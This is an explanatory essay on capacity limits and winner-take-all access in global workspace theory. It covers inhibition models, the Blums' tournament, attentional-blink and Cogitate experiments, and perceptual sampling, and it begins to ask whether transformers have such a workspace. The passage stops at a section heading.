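# Capacity limits and winner-take-all access in global workspace theory, and whether a transformer has them

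## What a global workspace is, and what a limit on it means

Global workspace theory is an account of how a mind with many specialised parts, which psychologists call modules, shares information among them. The modules work in parallel and largely on their own. One recognises faces, another parses sentences, and another keeps the body upright. They also share a common channel, the global workspace. Modules compete to put content into the workspace, which holds the winning content briefly before all or very many of the modules receive it at once, a step called broadcast. The channel admits little at a time, and in most versions of the theory, content that gets in keeps its rivals out. Theorists have given several reasons for this narrowness, and those reasons bear on the newer question of whether a transformer, the kind of neural network behind current language models, has anything that serves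 the same function.

The neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2001) describe a module as a process that handles one kind of input, runs automatically, and holds information that other modules can't access. Many modules can run at once, as long as they don't make conflicting demands on the same circuits. The objective difficulty of a computation is a poor predictor of whether modules can do it unaided. Reading a word takes a lot of processing but no effort, whereas subtracting 8 from 21 is a much simpler computation that still needs attention, because most people have no automatic routine for it.

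Dehaene (2026), in *Qu'est-ce que la conscience et quels sont ses mécanismes cérébraux ?*, a lecture course at the Collège de France, illustrates the difference a workspace makes with a fuel warning light. A car's electronics detect that the tank is low and switch on the light, but the information stays in one program and has no effect on the rest. A driver who notices the light can mention it to a passenger, recall where the last petrol station was, estimate whether the tank will last to the next town and change route, because speech, memory, arithmetic and steering have all received the same information. Baars, Franklin and Ramsoy (2013), in *Global Workspace Dynamics*, compare broadcast to a fire alarm to explain why every process receives an item that most will not use. Nobody can know in advance exactly who will have to respond, so the alarm goes to everyone, and people interpret it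 according to where they are.

The psychologist Bernard Baars set out the theory in his 1988 book *A Cognitive Theory of Consciousness*. He took the architecture from artificial intelligence, and Baars, Geld and Kozma (2021), in *Global Workspace Theory (GWT) and Prefrontal Cortex*, credit it to the research groups of Allen Newell and Herbert Simon. In those groups' designs, also called blackboards, a global workspace was a short-lived memory that let many specialised programs solve a problem together. Baars connected the architecture to consciousness, which Newell and Simon's tradition had not done. Newman and Baars (1993) describe a version in which a coalition of processors comes to dominate the workspace and forms a single message, every processor receives the message, and all of them then compete over the next one in a repeating cycle.

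Baars's favourite metaphor for a global workspace was a theatre, with a bright stage, a dark auditorium and people working behind the scenes. The philosopher Daniel Dennett attacked one version of this metaphor, in which everything comes together at a single spot in the brain. Baars and McGovern (1996), in *Cognitive views of consciousness*, reply that no current model needs such a spot, because the contents of consciousness are whatever the brain is distributing widely at the time. If they are right, a workspace can be a pattern of communication rather than a distinct component, so someone looking for one in an unfamiliar system should not expect clear boundaries.

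The neuronal version of the theory is similar. *A neuronal model of a global workspace in effortful cognitive tasks* (Dehaene, Kerszberg and Changeux, 1998) divides the brain into two computational spaces. One consists of specialised processors, whose connections are mostly local or medium-range. The other consists of neurons with long axons that link distant areas of the cortex in both directions. These workspace neurons are scattered among other neurons, more densely in some prefrontal and parietal areas than elsewhere. Their downward connections can amplify one processor's signals and suppress another's, thereby controlling what enters the workspace. Entry occurs through ignition, a sudden, self-amplifying spread of activity. In 2001, Dehaene and Naccache extended the model into a general framework for consciousness and named five kinds of system that the workspace must connect: perception,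 movement, long-term memory, evaluation, and the attention circuits that direct focus. The workspace gives them a common "communication protocol", so systems that are not directly connected can still exchange contents.

These authors all present their work as a theory of consciousness, so it helps to distinguish *access*, which means that information is available for report, reasoning and the control of action, from *felt experience*, which is what it is like to have it. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, hold that entry into the workspace is all there is to being conscious of something, while Victor Lamme, Ned Block and others suspect that some experience never becomes available for report. How much a workspace holds and what it shuts out are questions about access, so the two camps can answer them in the same way.

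### Why a narrow channel is a puzzle

Baars began by contrasting the enormous amount the nervous system does at once, mostly without consciousness, with the serial stream of very limited capacity that emerges from it. Baars and McGovern call it a paradox that such limited contents should give access to the brain's vast store of knowledge and skill. They cite memory research showing that people can keep about seven words or numbers in mind while they rehearse them, and three or four when they can't rehearse them. They put the limit for conscious content as a whole even lower, at a single scene, intention or daydream at any moment.

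The narrow channel is also poor at computation. Baars and McGovern give the example of multiplying 23 by 79 in the head. Most people find this slow and error-prone, although it is a far smaller task than the grammatical analysis they unconsciously perform on every sentence they read. With practice, parts of such a task become automatic and drop out of consciousness, and performance improves. The workspace is therefore unlikely to exist for efficient computation. It lets people combine knowledge from previously unconnected sources and deal with new situations. Given these uses, one would expect the channel to be wider.

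Baars, Franklin and Ramsoy give the workspace an operating cycle of 100 to 200 milliseconds, which allows five to ten contents a second. Over a longer period, the range of possible contents has no obvious limit. This partly explains how a workspace that holds little at any moment can still carry a lot over time, but it doesn't explain why the contents have to take turns.

The same three authors write that the reason for the limit "has not yet received a satisfactory explanation". They suggest that a capacity of one to four unrelated items may be the "biological price to pay for global access". If the limit is only a side effect of sending signals over long distances in living tissue, a machine with different hardware might avoid it and lose nothing. But if the limit serves a function, any system that needs that function must have either a narrow channel or a substitute for one. Theorists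 have proposed three such functions: keeping one coherent interpretation of the world, settling conflicts between modules, and coordinating the system as a whole.

### Three properties in one word

A "limited" workspace can have any of three properties, which theorists often assert together. To distinguish them, let $w_i$ be the strength with which candidate content $i$ is present in the workspace, with $w_i = 0$ if it is absent.

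A **capacity limit** is a bound on how much the workspace holds at one time. The bound can apply to the total, $\sum_i w_i \le C$, or to the number of candidates with $w_i$ above zero. A household internet connection has a capacity limit but neither of the other two properties. Two films can stream at once, each at half the quality, so each is only partly admitted. The connection also carries both films even if they are documentaries that contradict each other.

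**Exclusivity** is the rule that incompatible contents cannot be in the workspace together. If $i$ and $j$ are incompatible, at least one of $w_i$ and $w_j$ is zero. The rule still allows a content to have any degree of strength, and it doesn't limit how many compatible contents the workspace can hold. Similarly, a bank account cannot be in credit and overdrawn at once, but it can be in credit by any amount, and the bank can open any number of accounts.

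**All-or-none entry** means that as the evidence for a candidate grows smoothly, $w_i$ stays at zero and then jumps to some substantial level, with no stable value in between. The alarms on a control panel behave like this. Each is silent until its sensor passes a threshold, and then it rings at full volume. Every alarm can ring at the same time, so there is no capacity limit, and if one sensor is faulty, the alarm for an overheated boiler can ring alongside the alarm for a frozen one. Dehaene and Naccache argue in their 2026 commentary that the contents of a workspace may still vary in intensity, but their presence should be all or nothing.

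In the founding paper of the neuronal version of the theory, Dehaene and colleagues describe workspace activity as sudden, coherent and exclusive. They say that only one representation can be active at a time, which they call an "all-or-none invasive property", whereas several representations can exist side by side in the peripheral processors. This may well be a correct description of their model, since the wiring they propose could produce all three effects. But presenting the three together makes it easy to assume that evidence for one is evidence for the others.

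Capacity limits and exclusivity are easy to confuse partly because a workspace with room for exactly one content has both. Nothing else can be present alongside that content, whether it is compatible or not. A workspace with room for four could hold two pairs of contradictory claims unless some further rule prevents it. Exclusivity doesn't imply a small capacity either, since a workspace that bars only contradictions could hold a thousand facts that agree with one another. Nor does having room for only one content guarantee that it enters abruptly, because it could fade in gradually.

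**Winner-take-all access** means that one candidate enters the workspace fully and its rivals stay out entirely. This requires both exclusivity among the rivals and all-or-none entry, but it does not specify how many separate contests the workspace can host at once.

Other texts by the same theorists do treat the properties separately. In their 2013 paper, Baars, Franklin and Ramsoy list the internal consistency of conscious contents and their limited capacity as separate items. They explain consistency by the tendency of mutually exclusive broadcasts to degrade each other, but find no good explanation in the literature for limited capacity. In 2026, Dehaene and Naccache treated ignition and limited capacity as two signatures of conscious access. When they applied this distinction to Anthropic's language model Claude, they accepted the evidence that a certain part of the model's activity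 has a limited capacity, but wrote in the same commentary that ignition "remains to be fully demonstrated".

Any figure for capacity also depends on what counts as one content. A street scene with a bus, a dog and a wet pavement is one content if the modules have bound it into a single representation, but at least three if one counts objects. Two researchers who count differently could correctly report capacities of one and twenty-five for the same workspace. This is why the estimate of one to four applies to *unrelated* items.

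The three jobs that theorists assign to the narrow channel may require different properties. Keeping one coherent interpretation seems to require exclusivity, because it rules out holding two readings of an ambiguous picture at once, but it gives no obvious reason to exclude a second fact that fits the first. When two modules would move the same hand in opposite directions, one has to give way completely, which seems to favour all-or-none entry, at least for the modules in conflict. Coordination requires many parts to work from the same content. That may call for a small capacity, or only for a common source, of any size, that every part can read. Each argument might turn out to support more or less than this.

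### The parts of a transformer

Some researchers have built explicit workspaces into artificial networks. *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) mentions several, including a Global Key-Value Workspace inside language models that other developers had already trained. An ordinary transformer isn't designed with a workspace, but Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic report in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* that training produces something similar, a sparse set of directions they call the J-space. We need to name a few parts of a transformer before asking whether any stage of it selects one content for the whole system.

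A transformer receives text as **tokens**, which are words or pieces of words. Each token occupies a **position**, and each position has its own running computation. If every word is one token, the fragment "The river burst its" has four positions. At each of them the model maintains a long list of numbers, a vector, and this vector is the **residual stream**. The model consists of a stack of **layers**, which work in a fixed order. Every layer reads the vector at each position, computes something from it and adds the result back:

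$$x_i^{\text{new}} = x_i^{\text{old}} + (\text{what the layer computes for position } i).$$

A layer can only add, though what it adds may cancel something that was already there.

A layer does some of its computation on each position's vector separately. The rest comes from its **attention heads**, which carry information between positions. For position $i$, a head gives each position $j$ up to and including $i$ a nonnegative weight $a_{ij}$, and these weights sum to one. The head then takes a piece of information $v_j$ from each of those positions and delivers the weighted sum $\sum_j a_{ij} v_j$ to position $i$. At "its", one head might put a weight of 0.8 on "river" and spread the remaining 0.2 over the other words, so the position receives mostly information about the river. A layer has many heads working in parallel, each with its own weights.

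A **forward pass** is one run through all the layers. Within a pass, information travels from lower layers to higher ones and from earlier positions to later ones, never back. Dehaene and Naccache regard this one-way flow as a key difference from the brain, where loops of activity keep a content in the workspace. At the end of the pass, the model turns the vector at the last position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. After "The river burst its", the token "banks" might get 0.9, with the rest spread over thousands of others. A separate step, **sampling**, draws one token according to these probabilities. The program adds that token to the text as a new position, and the next forward pass begins.

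## How one content wins the competition

More than one mechanism can produce winner-take-all access. Neuroscientists usually derive it from populations of neurons that suppress each other. The computer scientists Lenore and Manuel Blum derive it from a knockout tournament with an element of chance. Both mechanisms admit one content to the workspace and exclude the rest, but the same candidates can yield different winners.

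### Two populations that inhibit each other

Suppose one population of neurons stands for a face and another for a house, with firing rates $r_1$ and $r_2$. Each population receives an input, $I_1$ or $I_2$, from the modules that favour its content. Each also excites itself with strength $w$ and inhibits its rival with strength $g$. A simple pair of equations describes how the rates change:

$$\frac{dr_1}{dt} = -r_1 + \max(0,\; I_1 + w r_1 - g r_2)$$

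$$\frac{dr_2}{dt} = -r_2 + \max(0,\; I_2 + w r_2 - g r_1)$$

The first term makes activity decay unless something sustains it. The second term is the population's drive, which can't go below zero because inhibition can silence neurons but can't make their firing rate negative.

While both drives are positive, the maximum makes no difference, and subtracting the second equation from the first gives an equation for the gap $D = r_1 - r_2$:

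$$\frac{dD}{dt} = (I_1 - I_2) + (w + g - 1)\,D.$$

If $w + g$ is less than 1, the last term counteracts any widening of the gap, and the two populations settle at different but stable levels. If $w + g$ is more than 1, the same term widens the gap, which grows exponentially. Self-excitation contributes because the more active population excites itself more. Inhibition contributes because the more active population suppresses the other and so receives less inhibition in return.

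Let the face's input be 1.05 and the other content's 1.00, a 5% advantage for the face, and let $g$ be 0.6. With weak self-excitation, $w = 0.2$, the rates settle at about 0.86 and 0.61, and both contents partly enter the workspace. With $w = 0.8$, the sum $w + g$ is 1.4. If both populations start from zero, the gap between their rates then grows as $D(t) = 0.125\,(e^{0.4t} - 1)$ until one drive reaches zero.

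| Time | Face ($r_1$) | House ($r_2$) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.10 | 0.95 |
| 4 | 1.48 | 0.98 |
| 6 | 1.90 | 0.64 |
| 10 | 3.48 | 0.02 |
| 20 | 5.01 | 0.00 |

At first, both populations become more active and their rates stay close, but then the house falls behind. Its drive reaches zero at about time 6.8, when its rate is still 0.38, and from then on its activity only decays. Once the face's 5% advantage in input has silenced the house completely, the face's rate follows $dr_1/dt = 1.05 - 0.2\,r_1$ and settles at $1.05/0.2 = 5.25$.

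The larger input doesn't always win. If the house starts more than 0.125 ahead, its lead grows, and it settles at 5.00 with the face silent. An established winner is much harder to displace. A face population that has settled at 5.25 inhibits the house with a strength of $0.6 \times 5.25 = 3.15$, so the house needs an input above 3.15, three times the face's own, before it can fire. A content that arrives late can therefore lose to one it would easily have beaten if both had started together.

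These equations give all-or-none entry only when there is a rival. When a face competes with a house whose input is 1.00, the face's settled rate jumps from 0 to 5.05 as its input rises from 0.99 to 1.01. A face with no rival settles at five times its input, so a faint stimulus produces faint activity. A system could therefore have all-or-none competition between contents and still admit a lone content gradually.

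### Ignition

The neuronal version of workspace theory also predicts a threshold for a stimulus with no rival. This threshold requires an additional mechanism, feedback that sustains itself once activity is strong enough. Dehaene, Sergent and Changeux simulated this in 2003 with a network of spiking neurons, which Dehaene describes in *Bref historique des recherches sur la conscience* (2026). The network has four areas, one above another. Fast connections carry a stimulus upwards, and slower connections carry signals back down. The upward wave grows smoothly with the strength of the stimulus. If the wave is strong enough when it reaches the top, the downward signals amplify activity in the lower areas, which then send more upwards, and the loop ignites. A weaker wave fades. Near the threshold, the same stimulus sometimes ignites the loop and sometimes does not, so late activity tends to be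 bimodal, either high or low and seldom in between.

In a later lecture, *La “distillation” des corrélats neuronaux de la perception consciente* (2026), Dehaene estimates that ignition lasts at least roughly 100 to 200 milliseconds. Only some of the workspace neurons take part, and the content depends on which ones. If all the workspace neurons fired together, the result would be an epileptic seizure. Dehaene and Changeux (2011) list the experimental signs of ignition as late amplification of sensory activity, synchrony between distant areas, and activation of a large network in prefrontal and parietal cortex.

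The 2003 network also reproduces the **attentional blink**, in which people miss the second of two targets that appear in quick succession. In the simulation, each target has its own lower areas, but the two share the upper areas, where the populations that represent them inhibit each other. The first target ignites the loop. The second still activates its own lower areas as usual, but the first target's populations then suppress it in the upper areas. According to Dehaene, the model predicts that the blink should be all-or-none, should last longer when the first target is harder to process, and requires only that the person consciously perceived the first target.

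A follow-up simulation by Dehaene and Changeux in 2005 adds spontaneous ignition, in which the workspace becomes active without any stimulus, as it might during a train of thought. This activity can keep an external stimulus from entering the workspace. It is one possible cause of **inattentional blindness**, the failure to notice something in plain view while attending to something else.

Albantakis (2025), in *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness*, observes that simulations like these are designed to reproduce particular findings, such as ignition and the blink, rather than to identify the smallest mechanism that would suffice for a workspace. They show that the proposed wiring can produce a blink, but not whether other wiring could do the same.

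### A tournament that the strongest can lose

The Blums' Conscious Turing Machine, published in 2021, is an attempt at a minimal mechanism for this competition. Albantakis describes it as a formal version of Baars's theatre that puts simplicity ahead of biological detail. It has many processors and a stage with room for one item. In every round, each processor submits a content weighted by its importance. The contents compete in pairs, and the winners compete in pairs again, until one content reaches the stage and the machine broadcasts it to all the processors.

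Let $f(a)$ be the weight of content $a$. When $a$ meets $b$, it wins with probability

$$\frac{f(a)}{f(a) + f(b)},$$

and the winner carries the sum $f(a) + f(b)$ into its next match. Suppose that four contents have weights of 4, 3, 2 and 1, and that the 4 meets the 3 while the 2 meets the 1. The 4 wins its match with probability 4/7 and goes on with a weight of 7. Whichever content wins the other match arrives with a weight of 3. The 4 therefore wins the final with probability 7/10, and its chance of winning the whole tournament is $4/7 \times 7/10 = 40\%$. The same calculation gives the others 30%, 20% and 10%.

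Because winners carry the sum forward, the draw doesn't affect a content's chance of winning. The denominator in each match becomes the numerator in the next, so the two cancel, leaving each content's own weight divided by the total weight. If winners carried only their own weight, the content with weight 4 would win 41% of the time in this draw but 49% if it had met the content with weight 1 first.

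The tournament admits exactly one content per round, as strictly as any network of inhibitory neurons, yet the strongest candidate loses 60% of the time. Winner-take-all access determines what happens to the losers but doesn't specify how the system picks the winner. Chance can be useful, because if the highest weight always won, the machine would broadcast the same content until the weights changed. Under the Blums' rule, the content with a weight of 1 has an 88% chance of being broadcast at least once in 20 rounds. Random fluctuations could have a similar effect in the inhibition model, where a chance lead of little more than 0.125 near the start is enough for the house to beat the face.

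The two mechanisms need different wiring. With 1,024 candidates, direct mutual inhibition requires connections between 523,776 pairs, although a shared pool of inhibitory neurons could replace most of them. The tournament requires 1,023 matches on ten levels, and only the winner of the final reaches the stage. The tournament is a simple selection stage, since every candidate must go through it and choosing one excludes the others for the whole machine. It involves no self-sustaining feedback and no threshold for entry, so a system without ignition may still have winner-take-all access.

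### What people see when two targets compete

Researchers can use the blink to test directly whether human access is all-or-none. If they only ask people whether they saw a target, every answer will be yes or no, even if perception was gradual. Dehaene, in *Conscious and Nonconscious Processes*, therefore suggests measuring perception on every trial, possibly with a graded scale. In 2004, Claire Sergent and Dehaene asked participants to rate the visibility of target words during the blink on a continuous scale, and the participants used it as if it had only two values. They either identified a word as accurately as they identified words outside the blink or didn't detect it at all.

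In 2005, Sergent, Sylvain Baillet and Dehaene combined visibility ratings with scalp recordings of the brain's electrical activity. Participants watched a stream of letter strings, identified a first target such as XOOX, and rated the visibility of a second target, such as the French number word CINQ, which appeared after a variable lag. The earliest brain responses to the second target were intact even when participants didn't see it. Activity on seen and unseen trials diverged at around 270 milliseconds. Dehaene (2026) quotes the study's conclusion that conscious report seems to depend mostly on later waves, which are bimodal like the ratings. One of these is the P3b, a slow positive wave that often begins about 300 milliseconds after a stimulus. *Towards a bridge between intracerebral and surface EEG signatures of conscious report* describes one interpretation of the P3b, that it reflects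 widespread inhibition of groups of neurons irrelevant to the current content. On that interpretation, the wave may be a trace of the suppression of contents that lost the competition.

It is less clear how far the brain processes a losing stimulus before shutting it out. An earlier experiment decoded illusory surfaces from brain activity during the blink but not under masking, in which a second image hides the first. This suggested that a blinked stimulus gets further than a masked one. But *Perceptual and attentional impairments of conscious access involve distinct neural mechanisms* points out that the masking in that experiment also impaired performance much more than the blink did, and that some of the same processing survived when the masking was weaker. The blinked stimulus may have got further only because the blink was the weaker impairment.

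A content that loses the competition can also gain access later. When people have to respond quickly to two stimuli in a row, their second response is slow, which psychologists call the **psychological refractory period**. In 2012, Sébastien Marti, Mariano Sigman and Dehaene tested whether this delay and the blink come from the same bottleneck. Participants responded as fast as they could to a sound and then to a visual target among distractors, while the researchers recorded their brains' magnetic fields. With identical stimuli, participants missed the visual target on some trials and responded to it late on others. Visual areas processed the target the same way on both kinds of trial and distinguished it from the distractors. The trials differed in frontal activity after about 350 milliseconds, which was delayed when participants responded late and absent when they missed the target. The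 speed of the first task strongly influenced this timing.

This is good evidence for a single late bottleneck, but it doesn't show that the bottleneck is access itself. Both tasks required a quick decision, and people might be unable to make two decisions at once even if they were aware of both stimuli. Inattentional blindness has a similar ambiguity. Dehaene describes people tracking moving dots who fail to detect an image, and suggests that those who do detect it have probably switched away from the dots for a moment. Some of the people who didn't report the image may have noticed it and forgotten it before anyone asked.

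Experiments without a task can help separate access from decision. In 2021, Sergent and colleagues played sounds near the threshold of hearing to people who had nothing to do but listen. From about 250 to 300 milliseconds after a sound, the same sound led to sustained brain activity on some trials and none on others. When the researchers interrupted the listeners at random moments to ask what they were aware of, this late activity predicted the answers. The sounds had no obvious competing stimulus, so the result supports ignition for a lone stimulus, which mutual inhibition alone wouldn't produce. The sustained activity appeared in much the same network as during active reporting, but without some of its frontal parts.

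Other task-free results are harder to reconcile with late ignition. In *Human visual consciousness involves large scale cortical and subcortical networks*, the brain signals that appeared whether or not people reported what they saw were early and brief, while the P3 family of waves appeared only with a report. In *Evidence accumulation relates to perceptual consciousness and monitoring*, a participant let their mind wander during stimuli of between half and five times the threshold intensity, and 14 of 96 neurons became more active as intensity rose. This shows that stimuli can affect single neurons without a task, but a response that rises with intensity is not in itself evidence of a jump.

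The all-or-none ratings in the attentional blink don't depend on any particular brain wave. One such wave, the P3b, now looks like a poor sign of conscious access. Dehaene himself mentions evidence that it doesn't track conscious perception when people already have the target in working memory.

### The Cogitate collaboration

The largest test of the neuronal workspace so far is an adversarial collaboration, in which supporters of rival theories agree in advance on an experiment and on what would count against each theory. The Cogitate consortium compared the neuronal workspace with integrated information theory, which ties consciousness to the causal structure of a network and predicts that it arises mainly at the back of the cortex. *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska et al., 2025) reports results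 from 256 participants. Of these, 120 had functional MRI scans, 102 had magnetic recordings, and 34 were epilepsy patients with electrodes inside the skull. All of them watched for a few specified targets among clearly visible faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes, each shown for 0.5, 1.0 or 1.5 seconds.

Workspace theorists had predicted a brief ignition in prefrontal cortex when an image appeared and another when it vanished, because both events change what the person sees. The workspace could be inactive in between. Of the 655 prefrontal electrodes, 123 responded when an image appeared, but none showed the predicted pair of responses. A search with looser timing found one electrode that responded to both events, but earlier than predicted. The analysis was probably sensitive enough to detect such pairs, since it found them at ten electrodes in visual areas. The results also went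 against integrated information theory, which had predicted sustained synchrony within the back of the cortex.

Workspace theorists answered that the study had confirmed much of what they expected. *GNW theoretical framework and the ‘Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace’* cites the brief response after an image appeared, which occurred regardless of the image's duration or relevance to the task. It gives the predicted window as 200 to 800 milliseconds, wider than the 300 to 500 milliseconds in the Nature paper. It also argues that an experiment with only clearly visible images can't test the theory's most central claim, which concerns the contrast between conscious and non-conscious processing. That objection is sound. Participants saw one image at a time, well above threshold, so the experiment provides very little evidence about how contents compete or whether they enter the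 workspace all at once.

The missing response at the end of an image is harder to explain away. Dehaene replies that participants probably became aware of each image for a moment and then thought about something else, so its disappearance never entered the workspace. He denies that the second ignition was a core prediction and quotes the published protocol, in which it was expected only "if this offset is consciously detected". That condition was in the protocol from the start, so theorists didn't invent it to escape the result. But both sides had also agreed that a missing response would count as a challenge, and an image giving way to a blank screen is about as obvious a change as an experimenter can show.

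Independent evidence supports the idea that a stimulus can enter awareness after it has disappeared. In *Consciously detecting and recognizing a past visual word*, participants reported a masked written word better when a spoken word related in meaning followed it. They also detected its presence better and rated it as more visible, but were no better at reporting its position or whether it was in capitals.

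Lepauvre, Engeser, Dehaene and Melloni (2026) tested Dehaene's explanation more directly by adding a second task. Participants made quick decisions about sounds while watching images like those in the Cogitate experiment. If an image occupies the workspace, people should respond more slowly to a sound that arrives at the same moment. Dehaene reports that responses were slower for sounds that came just after an image appeared, even when the image required no response. Responses to sounds that came as an image vanished were delayed only very slightly, and that delay may have come from participants' expectations. These results fit the idea that an image occupies the workspace only briefly when it appears. They can't settle the dispute, because using delay as a measure of awareness assumes that every conscious content passes through the bottleneck. A critic could reply that people saw the image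 vanish without that content passing through the bottleneck.

The other difficulty is that prefrontal cortex may represent only part of what a person sees. Using electrodes there, Ferrante and colleagues could tell whether a participant was looking at a face or an object with about 70% accuracy, where chance is 50%. They found no information about which particular face or object it was. They could decode the direction a face was pointing from the back of the cortex with about 95% accuracy, but not from the prefrontal electrodes or scans. Magnetic recordings of prefrontal cortex gave 35%, where chance is 33%, and even that may have leaked in from elsewhere. Participants saw these details, so Ferrante and colleagues ask whether prefrontal cortex broadcasts everything a person is aware of or only abstract features such as category.

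Dehaene attributes the gap to coarse measurement. In monkeys, recordings from groups of individual neurons were enough to identify which of 10 to 15 pictures the animal was looking at, even when five pictures appeared in half a second. The Cogitate study had no recordings from single neurons, so human prefrontal cortex could hold the same detail without the study detecting it. Brain damage in humans gives some evidence that the prefrontal cortex affects access, whatever it represents. In 2009, Antoine Del Cul, Dehaene and colleagues briefly flashed digits, each followed by a mask, to 15 patients with damage to the left prefrontal cortex. The patients needed more favourable conditions than healthy people to see the digits. But when patients and healthy people gave the same answer about whether they had seen a digit, they named it equally accurately.

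## First reason: keeping one coherent interpretation

The Necker cube is a line drawing of a transparent cube that can be seen equally well as a solid object viewed from above or from below. Viewers see it flip between the two every few seconds, but they never see a mixture in which two corners of the front face lie at different depths. Baars (1988), in *A cognitive theory of consciousness*, treats the cube as typical of everything in the workspace. He argues that the workspace's contents must be internally consistent, whereas unconscious modules can contradict one another. A message lasts in the workspace only while the other modules at least tacitly accept it, so two contradictory messages can't both last.

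The visual system sometimes accepts a strange result to keep its interpretation consistent. The psychologist Adelbert Ames built a room that has walls of uneven height but looks rectangular from one viewpoint. A person who walks along the back wall seems to grow and shrink. The image can't be interpreted as showing both a rectangular room and a person of constant height, so the visual system gives up the constant height. Baars reports that if the observer throws a ping-pong ball against the far wall, the room starts to look crooked and the person stays the same size.

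Language is full of similar choices. Baars and McGovern point out that the Oxford English Dictionary uses 75,000 words to define "set". Yet someone reading about a tennis match is unlikely to notice more than one meaning. Baars cites evidence that the unnoticed meaning of an ambiguous word is active in the nervous system alongside the noticed one. He also claims that people can't think of two meanings at the same instant, but this claim seems to rest mostly on introspection. Puns are an awkward case for it because getting the joke requires both meanings, although people might alternate quickly between them.

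In **binocular rivalry**, each eye receives a different picture, such as a face on the left and a house on the right, and viewers mostly see one picture and then the other. Baars and colleagues cite rivalry as a well-known example of the consistency of conscious contents. But one picture does not always exclude the other. *Multistability and Perceptual Inference* (2012) discusses patchy percepts, fusion of the two images, and waves of change that travel across the picture. In a patchy percept, part of the face appears beside part of the house, so the pictures exclude each other at each place in the visual field but not across the whole field. In fusion, the two images may no longer be competing.

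### One sample from many possibilities

The consistency requirement doesn't determine which of several consistent readings becomes conscious. In his 2014 book *Consciousness and the Brain*, Dehaene proposes that unconscious processes work out many possible readings of a scene, each with a probability, and that conscious access samples one at random, with more probable readings drawn more often. On this account, the Necker cube flips because the brain keeps sampling and the two readings are about equally likely. Most scenes look stable because one reading is so probable that nearly every sample gives the same result. The rule resembles the Blums' tournament, with probability in place of importance.

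In *Attention as Inference*, Vul, Hanus and Kanwisher tested whether individual responses behave like samples by asking people for several guesses on each trial. Suppose letters flash past one at a time and a cue marks the tenth. People often name a neighbouring letter by mistake. Perhaps attention selects a single moment on each trial, sometimes too early and sometimes too late. If so, a person whose first guess is the eleventh letter should tend to be late with the second guess too. Or perhaps attention takes in several letters to different degrees on every trial, and each guess is a separate draw from them. Then the direction of the first error wouldn't predict the direction of the next. First guesses alone could look the same in both cases, so the test needs more than one guess per trial.

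The relation between guesses suggested that selection is graded in both space and time, and that each response is a sample from the result. Vul and colleagues extend this conclusion from responses to conscious states. Their evidence for that step is weaker, because someone might faintly experience several letters and sample only when asked to name one.

Moreno-Bote, Knill and Pouget (2011), in *Bayesian sampling in visual perception*, tested the idea on perception that changes spontaneously. Observers watched two sets of parallel bars drift across each other in different directions. Either set could appear to lie behind the other, and the apparent order switched from time to time. During each one-minute trial, observers held down a key to show which set they currently saw behind. The researchers varied two depth cues in each experiment. In the first, these were the bars' spacing and speed,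 and in the second, their spacing and binocular disparity, which is the small difference between the two eyes' images. Each experiment had four observers, and one person took part in both.

If perception samples from probabilities, then the share of time that each reading dominates should itself behave like a probability. Let $f_1$ be the share for one reading when only the first cue favours a side, and $f_2$ the share when only the second does. With both cues present, and assuming they provide independent evidence, the share should be

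$$f_{12} = \frac{f_1 f_2}{f_1 f_2 + (1-f_1)(1-f_2)}.$$

Two cues that each give 70% alone should give $0.49/(0.49+0.09)$, or about 84%, together. If perception followed the stronger cue, the share would stay at 70%. If the cues conflict, with one giving 80% and the other 40%, the formula predicts 73%, whereas following the stronger cue predicts 80%.

The observers' results closely matched the formula, which has no adjustable parameters, both when the cues agreed and when they conflicted, while the stronger-cue rule failed. Moreno-Bote and colleagues also simulated two populations of neurons that inhibit each other, with random noise to make them switch. The simulation matched the formula when the inputs from the two cues were added together. When the inputs combined nonlinearly, it still switched at random in a realistic way but no longer matched the formula. Random switching alone is therefore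 poor evidence that perception samples from the right probabilities, which makes the match in the human data more informative.

The match doesn't show how strongly perception favours the likelier reading, because the formula also holds if the brain raises every probability to some power before sampling. With two readings at 0.6 and 0.4, a power of 1 gives the likelier one 60% of the time, a power of 5 gives it 88% of the time, and a high enough power gives it almost always. The experiment also doesn't test whether people see only one reading at a time. Observers pressed neither key when what they saw was unclear, and the researchers calculated each share from the time when a key was down, so any mixed percepts would have been left out of the data.

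### A scene that no evidence supports

Sampling describes how a single reading might get in, but not why having a single reading would be useful. The best argument for its usefulness is that modules can each make a sensible choice and still arrive at an absurd combination. Suppose someone sees a dark shape in a field at dusk. Given its size in the image, three readings are possible:

| Distance ($a$) | Animal ($b$) | Probability |
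|---|---|---|
| Far ($a_2$) | Horse ($b_1$) | 0.4 |
| Near ($a_1$) | Dog ($b_2$) | 0.3 |
| Near ($a_1$) | Fox ($b_3$) | 0.3 |

One module estimates distance. The two readings with a near animal have a total probability of 0.6, so it picks "near". Another module identifies the animal. The horse has a probability of 0.4 and each of the others has 0.3, so it picks "horse". Each module has answered its own question correctly, but the combined result is a nearby horse, $(a_1, b_1)$, which has a probability of zero because a horse that close would look much bigger than this shape.

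Sampling each module independently doesn't solve the problem. If each module samples from its own probabilities, they combine "near" with "horse" 24% of the time and "far" with "dog" or "fox" another 24%, so almost half of all draws give an impossible scene. A single draw from the three complete readings always gives a possible scene, and broadcasting that reading gives every module the same distance and animal.

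This works only if each candidate for the workspace is a complete interpretation. If "near" and "horse" won separate contests and the workspace broadcast both, every module would receive the same impossible scene. In the version Newman and Baars describe, a coalition's joint message would meet this condition.

Baars thinks such problems are common because a small piece of information nearly always has more than one reading. In the children's rhyme "I scream, you scream, we all scream for ice cream", the sounds of "I scream" and "ice cream" can be identical. A module with only a vocabulary can't tell them apart, but one with rules of grammar can, because a noun should follow "for". Broadcasting the ambiguous sounds sends them to every module, including any that can help.

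Hearsay, an early speech-recognition program with a global workspace, worked this way. According to Baars, it could recognise almost 1,000 words from any male speaker in a normally noisy room. Then its developers found a better way to analyse sound, which let the acoustic module handle ambiguities that had previously required help from grammar and meaning. They built a successor, Harpy, without the distributed design. So a workspace improves coherence only when no module can resolve the ambiguity alone, which happens less often as the modules get better.

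### What happens to the rejected readings

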